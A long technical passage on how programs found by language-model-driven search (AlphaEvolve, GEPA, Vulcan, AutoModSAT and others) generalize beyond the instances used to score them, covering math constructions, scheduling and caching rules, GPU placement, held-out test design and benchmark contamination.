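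Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, which scores each program on a range of sizes, to get programs that work for every n. The easiest test was to find how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. AlphaEvolve found the correct formula, half the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, after one or two rounds. This success may come more from memorization than from generalization. The answer is in many textbooks, and the model's comments referred to harmonic numbers, the usual name for these sums, even though the prompt hid much of the context.

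Work on the finite-field Kakeya problem produced new results. The problem is set in a space of points with d coordinates, each from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator used each program to build sets for many large values of p, then averaged their normalized sizes. When a construction did well, the researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for an exact formula for the set's size, with a proof, and compared it with the measured sizes.

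In three dimensions, one construction has

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The formula cannot hold for the other odd primes, since for p = 7 it gives 128.5. AlphaProof, a system that writes machine-checkable proofs, turned Deep Think's argument into a proof in the formal language Lean.

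The constructions in four and five dimensions work for the same half of the primes, but their proofs were harder to check. In four dimensions, the size depends on elliptic curves, so the formula includes an error term that is not an exact expression in p. The researchers could not compare the formula with their measured sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked the proof by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand. All these results match the best earlier constructions in their two largest terms, and any improvement is only in the smaller terms.

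Some programs did well on only some sizes even though they were scored on many. In one problem, the goal is to overlap n thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. A construction by Keich works when n is a power of 2. AlphaEvolve extended it to other values, but the covered area jumped just after each power of 2 because the program placed the extra triangle far from the rest. An average over many n could easily have hidden these jumps, but the researchers noticed them on a graph and used further prompts to reduce them.

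How an evaluator averages scores also affects which sizes matter most. For the Thomson problem, which asks for the lowest-energy arrangement of N electrons on a sphere, the score was the mean energy over 21 values of N from 4 to 500. Energy grows roughly as N²/2, so the 500-electron arrangement contributed about 18,000 times as much to the score as the 5-electron one. Most of the programs found placed the electrons by simple rules and then improved the positions numerically, which made it hard to prove anything about their behaviour at large N.

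A construction can also be valid for every n without giving the best possible bound. The exact constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve quickly found an evenly spaced pattern that proves the constant is at least 3/2 − 1/(2n) for every n. This bound approaches 3/2, which mathematicians once believed to be the exact value. The general programs improved on this bound only after the researchers gave further hints.

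Fixed-size results can expose a mistaken general claim. The de Bruin–Sharma problem concerns inequalities between the zeros of a polynomial and the zeros of its derivative. The researchers thought they knew which pairs of constants make the inequality true for every degree n. AlphaEvolve's polynomials matched one of their limits, (n − 2)/n, for even n but suggested a lower value for odd n, about 0.543 instead of 0.6 at n = 5. Reaching the old limit requires real zeros of equal size that add up to zero, but an odd number of nonzero real values of equal size cannot add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues turned the corrected values into conjectures, which Tang later proved.

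Showing the model earlier solutions only for small n seemed to help its programs generalize, perhaps because it then had fewer particular cases to imitate. Simplifying constructions by hand also seemed to help. For Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think could hardly analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler ones and found a better construction that works in every fixed dimension from three upwards.

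Other ways of working with language models have since produced general formulas. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to find one for an open problem about highly symmetric networks. The formula splits all the connections of such a network into round trips that each visit every node exactly once.

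### Testing at further sizes, and proof

Testing a formula at sizes not used in the search can refute it with a single failure, but agreement is weaker evidence that the formula is correct. In the chord problem, the doubling pattern holds for the first five cases and fails at the sixth, which has 31 regions instead of 32. Similarly, a formula that holds for only half of all primes passes every test if the primes tested all happen to come from that half.

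Testing finitely many cases can prove a formula, but only if a separate argument limits what could happen in the untested cases. In the chord problem, if the number of regions is known to be a polynomial in n of degree at most 4, the first five values determine it. Likewise, four primes would settle the formula for the size of the three-dimensional Kakeya sets if that size were known to be a cubic polynomial in p for all the primes considered. This does not work in four dimensions, where the size is not a polynomial in p.

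A finite check can also fully verify a 4×4 multiplication scheme. Expanding the scheme gives 4,096 coefficients, each of which must match the value, 0 or 1, required by the definition of matrix multiplication. If they all match, the scheme is correct for all 4×4 matrices over the number system in question, and the recursion extends it to every larger size. Testing the scheme on a few random matrices in floating-point arithmetic would be a much weaker check, because rounding could hide a small error.

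The Lean proof for three-dimensional Kakeya sets shows that the construction works and how large it is, but does not show that it is the smallest possible. A separate theorem shows that no such set can have fewer than about p³/4 + p²/4 points. The first term of the new formula therefore cannot be improved, but a better construction might still reduce the second, which is now 7p²/8.

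## Scheduling, caching and placement rules fitted to recorded workloads

Operators of data centres and caches usually score a new rule on recordings of past work, so a search produces a rule that suits those recordings. No theorem guarantees that a scheduling rule fitted to last month's jobs will work well on next month's. How well it works later depends on how closely future work resembles the recordings.

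### Scoring by replay

A trace is a recording of a real system's workload, such as every request that reached a server during one week, with its time and size. A simulator replays the trace one event at a time. At each event, it applies the candidate rule, then updates the simulated system and the rule's score. A cache keeps copies of some objects in fast storage, and the rule determines which object to remove when space runs out. The usual score for a caching rule is the miss ratio, the share of requests for objects that are not in the cache.

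Suppose a cache holds two objects and the trace is A, B, A, C, A. The first requests for A, B and C miss under any rule. When C arrives, first in, first out (FIFO) removes A, which entered first, so the last request also misses. Least recently used (LRU) removes B, so the last request hits. If the last request is for B instead, FIFO hits and LRU misses. Both rules remove an object before the last request arrives, so a search on either trace would reward a lucky guess.

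In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran searches on ten problems in computer systems. They mostly used simulators because the code of a real system is often too long for a language model to read at once, and because a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster.

A trace ends before the new rule goes into use, so it cannot contain later changes in demand. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, distinguish changes that an operator knows about, such as new storage hardware, from gradual ones, such as the daily cycle of requests to a content server. A cloud provider may not see that a customer has changed its application. Traces also usually miss rare events. A one-week trace has about a 2% chance of containing an event that happens once a year on average.

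A trace also records how people and programs behaved under the old rule. If a better cache answers a program sooner, the program may send its next request sooner, but in the replay that request still arrives at its recorded time. This matters most in congestion control, where the rule sets how fast a computer sends data, which changes the delays the rule later reacts to. For that problem, Cheng and colleagues simulated the network instead of replaying a trace. Their evolved rule shortened the average queue by 49% at almost the same throughput, mainly because new transfers started at a tenth of the maximum rate. The test launched ten transfers almost at once towards a receiver that was already busy. Starting slowly suits that situation but would probably delay a short transfer on an idle network.

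The simulator must also be accurate for rules that nobody has tried before. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used a cache simulator that relies on each rule to report how much memory it needs per object. Several evolved rules, including the top scorer, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulated cache therefore held more objects than would fit in a real one, which raised the share of requests it could answer. This is a scoring fault rather than overfitting, and testing the simulator with human-written rules that report their memory correctly would not reveal it.

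### Spot instances and deadlines

Cloud providers rent out spare machines as spot instances, typically 60% to 90% below the regular on-demand price, but can take them back at any time. Every switch to a new machine adds setup time. A scheduler has to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible, and at each step it can use a spot instance if one is available, use an on-demand instance, or wait.

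The simple greedy rule uses spot instances when they are available and otherwise waits, until waiting longer would risk missing the deadline. Uniform Progress, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, spreads the work evenly over the available time. For a job of length d with deadline D, the expected progress after time t is t·d/D. If the job is behind, the rule uses a spot instance if one is available and an on-demand instance if not. A job on an on-demand instance stays there until it is ahead of schedule by twice the setup time. Otherwise, the rule uses a spot instance or waits for one.

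For example, a 40-hour job with a 50-hour deadline and a 0.2-hour setup time should have 8 hours of work complete after 10 hours. If only 7 are complete and no spot instance is available, the rule pays for an on-demand instance. Each hour on that instance gains 0.2 hours on the schedule, so getting 0.4 hours ahead takes 7 hours, ignoring the first setup.

The rule's weakness is that a job behind schedule must take every spot instance, even one that lasts only briefly. If the instance disappears after 15 minutes, the job spends 12 minutes on setup and only 3 on work, then needs another 12 minutes to move back to an on-demand instance.

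Cheng and colleagues searched for a better rule with GEPA, an open-source search system, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The search started from the greedy rule, ran for 100 iterations, took about five hours and cost less than $30. The evolved rule records at each step whether a spot instance was available and uses this history to calculate the average availability, the recent trend and the typical length of an uninterrupted run. It compares these with the slack, which is the time left before the deadline minus the time the job still needs.

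When the slack falls below a margin based on the 25th percentile of past run lengths, the rule moves the job to an on-demand instance. It takes the job off that instance only if the slack has recovered and the current spot run has lasted at least as long as the median run. When there is plenty of slack, the rule waits longer for a spot instance if availability is high and rising. Earlier candidates used the longest past run instead of percentiles, so a single unusual run could skew their decisions.

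The rule saved an average of 6% compared with Uniform Progress and 20% compared with the greedy rule. Its largest saving over Uniform Progress on a single trace was 35%. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier search with a different system, which gained 7% on average and at most 16.7% on a single trace.

Both searches used a 30% sample of the traces to limit overfitting, but the researchers calculated the final figures on the full set, which includes that sample. If every trace counts equally, the overall gain is 0.3 times the gain on the searched traces plus 0.7 times the gain on the others. An overall gain of 6% is therefore compatible with any of these combinations:

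| Gain on the searched 30% | Gain on the other 70% |
|---|---|
| 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 15% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 0% |

Unless the rule gained at least 20% on the searched traces, it must have some advantage on the unseen ones. But the 6% is not a held-out result, and it overstates the rule's gain on unseen traces by 30% of any gap between its gains on the two sets. The 35% is much weaker evidence because it is the best of many results and may come from a trace that the search used.

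The choice of search system matters too. Cheng and colleagues tried three systems with two language models each, and four of the six combinations had a higher average cost than Uniform Progress. The 6% figure comes from the best combination. Choosing that combination after seeing the results probably inflated the figure only slightly, since its three runs varied by about 0.5 cost units and it beat the next best by 3.4 units.

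In the *Vulcan* experiments, Dwivedula and colleagues searched for a rule using 5% of 21,600 simulated jobs. On the full set, their rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with the greedy rule. The Uniform Progress rule saved an average of about $1.45 per job, and it cost more than the greedy rule on 52% of the jobs. The full set includes the jobs used in the search, but this hardly affects the result, because if the rule had saved nothing on the other 95%, it would have needed to save about $142 on each searched job to reach the same average.

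This rule also uses availability history, which makes it unlikely that the idea suits only one sample. The rule's details may transfer less well. It treats spot instances as scarce if average availability is below 35%, or below 50% with only short runs in the last 18 steps, and 18 steps cover a different period if the step length changes. The 21,600 jobs combine many job settings with recordings for just four types of machine. Jobs that use the same recording are exposed to the same chance patterns, so they provide far less evidence than 21,600 independent recordings would.

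Cheng and colleagues also tested how much data the search needs. They set aside 70% of the data for testing, then ran one search on the remaining 30% and another on only 3% of it. The savings curves had similar shapes, and the greedy rule, Uniform Progress and the evolved rule ranked in the same order. In their recommendations, however, they cite this experiment as evidence that a search on a single availability pattern does worse on unseen workloads. Their advice may be sound, but the similarity of the curves does not support it.

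Another of their experiments varied how much feedback the search received. The search cut costs by 7.7% when given only the total cost, by 13.0% when also given the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when given a detailed breakdown of every trace. They attribute the fall from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. The extra detail might instead have distracted the model, and only separate scores for traces used in the search and unseen traces could distinguish the two explanations.

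An average can hide losses in particular settings. When the scheduler could also move jobs between regions, the *Vulcan* rule beat an extended version of Uniform Progress in only four of six scenarios.

### Placing models on GPUs

Prism is a system that serves several language models on a shared group of GPUs. Each model takes up memory, and its users' requests need more memory while the model works on them. Let a model's load be its request rate divided by the permitted response time. The pressure on a GPU is then

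pressure = (total load of its models) / (memory left after loading them)

A good placement keeps the highest pressure on any GPU low. The human-written rule, which has 45 lines, takes the models from highest load to lowest and puts each on the GPU with the lowest current pressure among those with room for it.

Zhou and colleagues examined two evolved replacements, both written by Claude Opus 4.6. The 66-line version from OpenEvolve, an open-source search system modelled on AlphaEvolve, sorts the models by load multiplied by size. It then chooses the GPU with the lowest score, which is the pressure after placement plus a penalty if that GPU would become the most loaded. The objective doesn't require large models to be placed first. Placing them first helped on the benchmark, but it can hurt when many small models have high loads.

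A constructed example shows both effects. There are two GPUs with 80 GB each and three models to place.

| Models (size, load) | Highest pressure, human rule | Highest pressure, 66-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB, 20; 10 GB, 10; 10 GB, 10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 40 GB, 2; 5 GB, 8; 5 GB, 8 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the human rule gives the small, busy model its own GPU and puts the other two together, for a pressure of 20/60. The evolved rule multiplies load by size and gets 80 for the busy model and 100 for each of the others. It places the other two first, on separate GPUs, so the busy model has to share with one of them and the pressure rises to 30/66. In the second row, the human rule puts the two busy models on separate GPUs, so the large model has to share with one of them. The evolved rule does better by giving the large model its own GPU. It would therefore be favoured on a benchmark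 with many lists like the second and rejected on one with many lists like the first.

The 456-line version came from Engram, a search system that carries findings from one run to the next. The program tries many orders and placement rules, then repeatedly moves or swaps models. It keeps a swap only if the pressure estimate falls immediately, so it can get stuck in a placement that no single swap improves. Its starting placements use a different rule from the human one, so they may not include the human placement. If the program always included that placement and returned the best one by the true score, its quality could never be worse than the human rule's, though it would still be slower. Zhou and colleagues report such quality losses from their manual analysis, but their later systematic search for failing workloads found only crashes and long running times in Engram's programs.

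The shorter, 66-line rule also takes longer to run, because for each GPU it considers, it checks all the others. With the same number of models, going from 10 to 100 GPUs makes the human rule about 10 times slower and the 66-line rule about 100 times slower. An operator who recalculates placements whenever demand shifts may therefore be using an outdated placement while the new one is being computed.

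The benchmark scores are no reason to prefer the longer programs. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, all six combinations of search system and language model reached average Prism scores between 26.16 and 26.26, compared with 21.89 for the human rule, but average program length ranged from 73 lines with OpenEvolve to 385 with ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system. The scores were probably near the maximum possible on those workloads, so the extra code made no measurable difference there, but it could still behave differently on other workloads.

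A related problem is how to divide a model among GPUs when its network consists of many parts, called experts, and some are much busier than others. A human-written rule goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and puts each on the least-loaded GPU with a free slot. Cheng and colleagues evolved a rule that assigns the sorted experts in a zigzag, forwards and then backwards across the GPUs, without using the loads again. It took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 693 for the human-written rule, and balanced the load equally well in a replay of conversations and maths problems.

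That equality depends on the loads. With loads of 9, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 and two GPUs with three slots each, the human-written rule gives totals of 11 and 11, while the zigzag gives 13 and 9. The weakness is not limited to evolved code, because a proprietary program written by human engineers, which took 19.5 milliseconds, already used a zigzag.

### Cache rules evolved on a single trace

Researchers can evolve a caching rule on one trace and replay it on many others, which allows a direct comparison between its performance on the search data and on other data. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead*, Dwivedula and colleagues evolved eight rules, each on a different trace. Four traces came from CloudPhysics, a collection of 105 week-long recordings of virtual machines, and four from a set of 14 recordings of Microsoft servers. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 candidates per search, and the eight searches cost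 about $7 in total.

On the trace used to evolve it, each evolved rule matched or beat all 14 existing rules in the comparison. The table shows the share of traces in the same collection on which each evolved rule beat all 14.

| Collection | Best rule | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudPhysics | 48% | 42% | 31% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 57% | 57% | 21% |

The Microsoft percentages correspond to 9, 8, 8 and 3 of 14 traces, so they seem to include the trace on which each rule evolved.

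Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that the rules do not overfit to a single trace. That conclusion is fair for the best rules, since beating 14 competitors at once is difficult. In the *Vulcan* paper, none of 17 existing algorithms was the best on even half of 106 CloudPhysics traces. One evolved rule from each collection also had the second-highest average improvement over FIFO, behind only GDSF, an established rule that accounts for object size and frequency of use. But the rules with 14% and 21% are closer to specialists, and their scores in the search did not reveal this.

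The CloudPhysics rule with 48% contains constants that could make it perform worse on other workloads. It adds 20 points for each access to an object and subtracts one point for every 300 units of time since the last access. If the same requests arrived ten times as slowly, this penalty would be ten times as large and the rule might remove different objects, whereas LRU and FIFO would remove the same ones as before. Other parts of the rule compare an object with percentiles of the cache's current contents, which adjust to each trace.

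In the *Vulcan* experiments, Dwivedula and colleagues scored caching rules on the first million requests of a trace during the search, then tested the evolved rules on the whole trace. They used eight traces from companies such as Meta and Twitter, with two cache sizes and with equal or varying object sizes, which gave 32 settings. The evolved rules beat all nine competitors in only two settings and were among the best three in 13.

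This result is much weaker than eight out of eight, but changes over time may not be the only reason. The competitors included stronger, machine-learned rules, and the traces were different. A cache also removes nothing until it is full, so the first million requests may show little about how a rule manages a large cache.

Specialization still helped in some settings. On one Twitter trace with a small cache, the evolved rule had a miss ratio of 35.4%, against 73.4% for SIEVE and 72.5% for S3-FIFO, two recent human-designed rules. But the miss ratio does not measure running time. On average, the evolved rules took 13.4 times as long as FIFO in the simulator, while SIEVE took 1.1 times as long. The search limited running time only through a 100-second cut-off.

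### From simulators to real machines

Replaying a rule on other traces does not show how it performs on other hardware. Dwivedula and colleagues tested performance across hardware with rules that decide which data to move from slow memory to fast memory. To save scarce equipment, they ran the search on a server whose remote memory they had artificially slowed down, then tested the rules on a machine with a real memory expansion card.

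On the real hardware, a rule evolved on GUPS, a benchmark with random memory accesses, ran GUPS 14.2% faster than the human-designed system ARMS did. It matched ARMS on three programs that the search had not used. The rule is only a few lines long. It scores each memory page by multiplying a recent average of its accesses by a factor between 1 and about 2.4, which is larger when use of the page is rising. Another rule, evolved on a graph-analysis program, reached only 96% of ARMS's performance on that same program. The researchers suspect that the program's irregular accesses are hard to capture by scoring pages one at a time, which would mean that the change of hardware did not cause the shortfall.

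AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling rule was tested more rigorously. According to the technical report on AlphaEvolve by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), the search scored candidates in a simulator on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. The team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google introduced it on all its machines. Measurements after the rollout showed that the rule recovered 0.7% of computing resources, which the report says confirmed the simulator's results.

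For each machine that could run a job, the rule calculates what share of the free processor capacity and of the free memory the job would take, and favours machines where both shares are small and similar. This avoids machines running out of memory while their processors are still partly idle. The formula has no thresholds and uses only ratios, so a change of units does not affect it. Google made the measurements itself, and only on its own workloads, but they include the demand and user reactions that a replay has to leave out.

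## Held-out tests: what to split, what to vary, and how they wear out

Before putting its data-centre scheduling rule into service, Google's team tested it on workloads that the search had not used. The 6% saving on spot instances is harder to interpret because the final measurement included traces from the search. A user can avoid this problem by deciding before the search starts which problem instances to use for the search and which to keep for the final test.

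### Search set, selection set, final set

The search set contains the instances whose scores go back to the language model. The selection set is used to choose a winner from the best programs. The final set is used only once, to measure the winner's performance.

Suppose a search tries a million packing rules on 20 lists each, which takes 20 million packings. The user runs the best 50 rules on 1,000 new lists and picks the one with the best average, which takes another 50,000 packings. The user then runs that rule and Best Fit on 5,000 unused lists and reports the difference, which takes another 10,000. If all the lists are equally long, the two extra sets add 0.3% to the computing time. They are hard to provide only when instances are scarce, as with recorded workloads.

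The finalists need a separate selection set because some of them reached the top through luck on the 20 lists. Choosing the winner on the selection set also inflates its score, but much less. If the 50 finalists are equally good and their scores vary by 1 percentage point from list to list, the winner's score on 1,000 lists is at most about 0.07 points too high. The final set has no such bias because no choice depends on it.

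The selection scores must never reach the model. Taking finalists from separate populations also helps, because 50 near-copies of one program leave little to choose between. Before testing on the final set, the user should write down the baseline, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. If the winner fails and the user goes back to improve it, the final set has become a selection set, and the next version needs a new final set.

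### Test sets that change one thing

A final test set from the same source as the search set can reveal only one of the three forms of overfitting, failure on new instances. Detecting failure on other distributions or at other sizes requires further test sets. If a test set differs from the search set in every respect, a bad result does not show which difference caused it.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a loss points to |
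|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The generator and its settings | Fitting to the scored instances |
| Distribution of item sizes | Number of items, capacity | Fitting to the distribution |
| Number of items | Distribution, capacity | Fitting to the problem size |
| Constraints | The items | Fitting to the distribution, since new situations arise |
| Units | Everything else | Fitting to the distribution, through absolute constants |

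The seed set comes first because, if a rule already loses its lead there, losing it on the other sets is weak evidence about the effects of distribution or size. The measure on every set is again the rule's lead over a fixed baseline.

Changing only one thing takes care, because adding items to a knapsack problem of fixed capacity also changes the kind of choice the rule is used to make. One solution is to test the rule both with the capacity fixed and with the capacity increased in proportion to the number of items.

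The units test requires no statistics. If changing the units changes the rule's choices on even one list, the rule depends on the units, as c12 does.

Some evaluators are random, so the same rule can get different scores on the same workload. In Cheng and colleagues' network simulation, data transfers started at random moments within a 10-millisecond window. GEPA, one of their three search systems, rejected 89% to 97% of proposals in this simulation because it compared noisy scores on small samples. They recommend evaluating each candidate several times and using the median score.

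These sets cover changes that the user can foresee. Finding the inputs on which a rule does worst takes a separate search.

### Splitting traces by time

Recorded workloads need a different kind of split, because neighbouring parts of a trace resemble each other. If a user randomly assigns 70% of the hours in a trace to the search, 91% of the remaining hours have at least one neighbouring hour in the search set. The same popular files, busy customers and machine failures then appear in both sets, so a rule can do well on the held-out hours by fitting temporary conditions.

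Slow changes have the same effect. Suppose the best value for a rule's threshold rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 100 days, and the loss on each day is the distance between the rule's threshold and that day's best value. With a random split, the search trains on days from the whole period and settles on a threshold of about 50, which gives an average loss of about 25 on the held-out days. With a time-ordered split, the search trains on only the first 70 days and settles on 35, which gives an average loss of 50 on the last 30 days. If the user then refits the threshold on all 100 days and uses it for the next 30, while the best value keeps rising at the same rate, the average loss is 65. Both tests underestimated this loss, the random split by about 40 and the time-ordered split by 15.

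The search period and the test period should be separated by a gap at least as long as a typical job runs or a cached object stays in use. Otherwise some jobs or objects will fall in both periods. When there are traces from many machines, the test period should come after the search period on every machine, because an outage or a holiday affects many machines at once. A single test period gives only one sample of how the workload changes. Moving the split forward month by month and repeating the search gives several, though the early searches have less data.

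A random split is fine for instances from a generator, because they have no order in time. For traces, it tests only whether a rule has overfit to chance features of particular hours within a known period.

### A worked case: SAT solvers

A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values of a logical formula's variables that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) evolved specialized solvers. They tested some of them on new instances of the same kind and all of them on other kinds.

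Their system, AutoModSAT, starts from a solver called ModSAT, in which a language model can rewrite seven functions, such as the one that decides when to restart. A preliminary search picks four of the seven for each dataset, and the main search then makes 50 attempts to improve them. The score is the average running time, where any instance the solver does not finish within 5,000 seconds counts as 10,000 seconds.

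The researchers ran a separate search on each of 11 datasets with 20 to 88 instances. They excluded competition families with fewer than 20 instances because the search could easily overfit to them. Their main result, an average improvement of over 40% on ModSAT, was apparently measured on the same instances that guided the search.

For five problem families, they also collected instances that the search had not used. The table shows how much the evolved solver reduced ModSAT's score on both sets, and how many of the new instances three solvers finished. The "best rival" is the other solver, tuned or not, with the best score.

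| Family | New instances | Gain, search instances | Gain, new instances | Solved by ModSAT | Solved by best rival | Solved by evolved solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social golfer | 19 | 7% | 15% | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Argumentation | 100 | 31% | 21% | 41 | 50 | 54 |
| Hamiltonian | 100 | 77% | 86% | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 88 | 19% | 19% | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Knight's tour | 56 | 11% | 11% | 7 | 11 | 13 |

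The average gain was 29% on the search instances and 30% on the new ones. The gain dropped clearly only on argumentation, where two thirds of it remained. This fits selection theory, since luck can inflate the best of 50 attempts far less than the best of a million. But the two largest gains in the headline result, 92% on a second argumentation dataset and 84% on register allocation, came from solvers that were not tested on new instances.

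The published figures also contain some errors. They list MiniSat, an older solver in the comparison, as leaving 10 of the 100 Hamiltonian instances unsolved and averaging 980 seconds, but those ten instances alone would bring the average to at least 1,000 seconds. The evolved solvers' figures show no such contradiction.

Sun, Ye and colleagues then ran each of the 11 evolved solvers on the other ten datasets. Of these 110 results, 49 were better than ModSAT's, but those 49 were very unevenly spread.

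| Dataset | Imported solvers (of 10) that beat ModSAT |
|---|---|
| Knight's tour | 10 |
| Minesweeper | 9 |
| Argumentation 2023 and 2024 | 8 each |
| Hamiltonian, circuit equivalence | 6 each |
| Social golfer, hash-table safety | 1 each |
| Cryptography, register allocation, Zamkeller | 0 |

On register allocation, ModSAT solved 6 of 20 instances and the solver evolved for that dataset solved 18. None of the ten solvers evolved for other datasets solved more than 3. But on knight's tours, every solver evolved for another dataset did better than ModSAT, so some of the changes to ModSAT must be useful beyond one dataset. The solver evolved for a given dataset still had the best score on 10 of the 11 datasets.

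The researchers single out the Hamiltonian solver as broadly useful. It beat ModSAT on five of the ten other datasets, but the solvers evolved on social golfer and hash-table safety each beat ModSAT on six. On circuit equivalence, the Hamiltonian solver solved 38 of 50 instances, ten fewer than ModSAT.

### Hidden instances in two benchmarks

Two benchmarks for language models that write optimization programs make the separation part of their rules. *HeuriGym* (2025) covers nine problems, such as crew scheduling for airlines. For each problem, the model receives five small demonstration instances and up to ten rounds of feedback on them. The benchmark then tests the model's programs on 218 evaluation instances, which are at least ten times as large.

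*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 problems with 6,482 test instances. A search system submits 64 candidate programs and receives their scores on a development set. The highest-scoring candidate then runs on hidden test instances. The development set is therefore used for both search and selection. This does not bias the test score, but selecting on a separate set might have yielded a better program.

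The main results of both benchmarks include scores on the hidden instances but not the matching scores on the visible ones, so neither gives a figure for the drop between them. In *HeuriGym*, any drop would reflect both new instances and a large change in size. Sun, Feng and colleagues plot the average score over the 64 steps, and the curve for FunSearch ends at its final test score of 0.842. The curve levels off after about 50 steps and does not fall, so the longer search apparently did not hurt performance on hidden instances. The development score may still have risen more than the test score.

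*HeuriGym* also varied the number of demonstrations. Its main score combines the share of valid solutions with their quality relative to an expert's program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.600 with no demonstrations, 0.536 with about half of them and 0.617 with all of them. The paper attributes the dip to overfitting, because three demonstrations may not represent the rest.

The evidence for this is weak. The number of valid solutions fell from 128 to 111 and then rose to 141, but each problem has between 14 and 31 evaluation instances, so one faulty program could explain the whole drop. The paper also reports the pickup-and-delivery problem separately, and the score there rose from 0.235 to 0.283 to 0.420.

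### How much to tell the search

Cheng and colleagues recommend matching the level of detail in the feedback to the problem. When one evaluation produces many results, such as a cost for each trace, giving the model the separate results shows it where its rule fails. GEPA, which does this, found the best programs for all four problems of this kind when GPT-5 wrote the code. With Gemini 3.0, it came first on one of the four and tied on another. The search systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

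In their spot-instance experiment, more detailed feedback helped only up to a point. A full breakdown of every trace saved less than feedback on the five worst scenarios. They attribute this to overfitting, but the experiment cannot rule out other causes.

To limit overfitting, they recommend a separate validation set, a penalty for long programs, and varied workloads that include edge cases. They report that on a task with noisy measurements, 174-line programs from one search system generalized better than 868-line programs from another.

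Feedback that a program broke a constraint applies to every instance, whereas a score for one instance also reflects that instance's peculiarities. In *HeuriGym*, a plain loop that returned error messages and constraint checks to Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 142 of the 218 instances. Three evolutionary systems with the same model solved between 104 and 109, and the paper attributes their lower totals mainly to the lack of such messages. A cautious search can therefore report errors in full and limit scores to averages for a few classes of instances.

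### How a test set wears out

A test set loses value each time the user acts on its result. Suppose a user tries 20 equally good versions of a rule on the same 100 test instances, and each version's lead over the baseline varies by 0.45 points from instance to instance. The best version will look about 0.08 points better than it is. This hardly matters for a lead of one point, but it would account for most of a lead of 0.1.

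If a generator produces the test instances, the user can replace a worn held-out set by changing the seed. Recorded workloads can't be regenerated this way, so it is better to divide the held-out data into several sealed parts at the start and open one for each major version. Users can judge how worn a set is by logging every evaluation on it, including those of rejected versions.

Publishing only the best run has a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues ran each search three times and reported averages. For ordering database transactions, GEPA with Gemini 3.0 scored 3,616 on average, with a spread of 481. If that is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, the best of three runs would on average score about 4,020, or 11% more. The program from that run may really be better, and a user who needs only one program can keep it after testing it on fresh instances. But its score would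 mislead anyone predicting the next run's score.

*HeuriGym* reports the highest score for each problem from its ten rounds. If the choice of round used the evaluation instances, as the reported shares of 218 suggest, the published scores are somewhat too high. They are also noisy. The score was 0.626 with at most five rounds of feedback and 0.617 with ten. The best of ten rounds cannot be worse than the best of the first five in the same run, so these must be separate runs, and chance alone can explain a difference of this size.

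A public benchmark becomes a less reliable test over time, even if each group uses it only once. When many groups test their methods on it and publish mainly the improvements, the published results are the best of many attempts. Later developers start from ideas that did well on it. Drawing new lists from the two FunSearch distributions removes any fit to particular lists, but not the field's adaptation to those distributions.

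The language model's training data may also include the benchmark. In the transaction task, Cheng and colleagues started a search from a random ordering, and it arrived at the best published rule. They think the paper on that rule was probably in the model's training data. They then changed the task so that the scheduler was given all the transactions in advance, a version with no previously known results. The search found a rule that clearly beat the published one, which is harder to explain by memorization.

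The CO-Bench problems come mainly from OR-Library, which has been public since 1990, so the model may have seen the test files in training even though they are hidden from the search system. *HeuriGym* tries to avoid this problem by excluding any topic whose most-cited paper has 1,000 citations or more, and it also holds back hundreds of further instances. One check is to compare the rule's lead on the public instances with its lead on newly generated instances of the same type and size. If the lead is much larger on the public ones, the model may have relied on memory.

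### Comparing a rule with its rivals

Two rules should run on the same instances, so that a hard list counts against both. If each rule's score has standard deviation σ across instances and the two scores have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, that is a tenth of the variance with separate instances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 7.85 times the variance of the difference, divided by δ². For σ = 1 point, this gives:

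| True difference | Same instances for both rules | Separate instances, per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7 | 63 |
| 0.2 points | 40 | 393 |
| 0.1 points | 157 | 1,570 |

The formula is unreliable for very small samples, and a user worried about a rare but serious failure needs many more instances. The instances must also be independent, unlike jobs replayed on the same recording.

On the 100 new SAT argumentation instances, the evolved solver solved 54 and the best rival 50. In a paired comparison, the most favourable case for the evolved solver is that it solved everything its rival did plus four more. Even then, a four-to-nil result would occur by chance one time in eight. Against ModSAT, which solved 41, the most favourable case is thirteen to nil, which would almost never occur by chance. Running times could strengthen either comparison, but the number of solved instances alone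 establishes only the lead over ModSAT.

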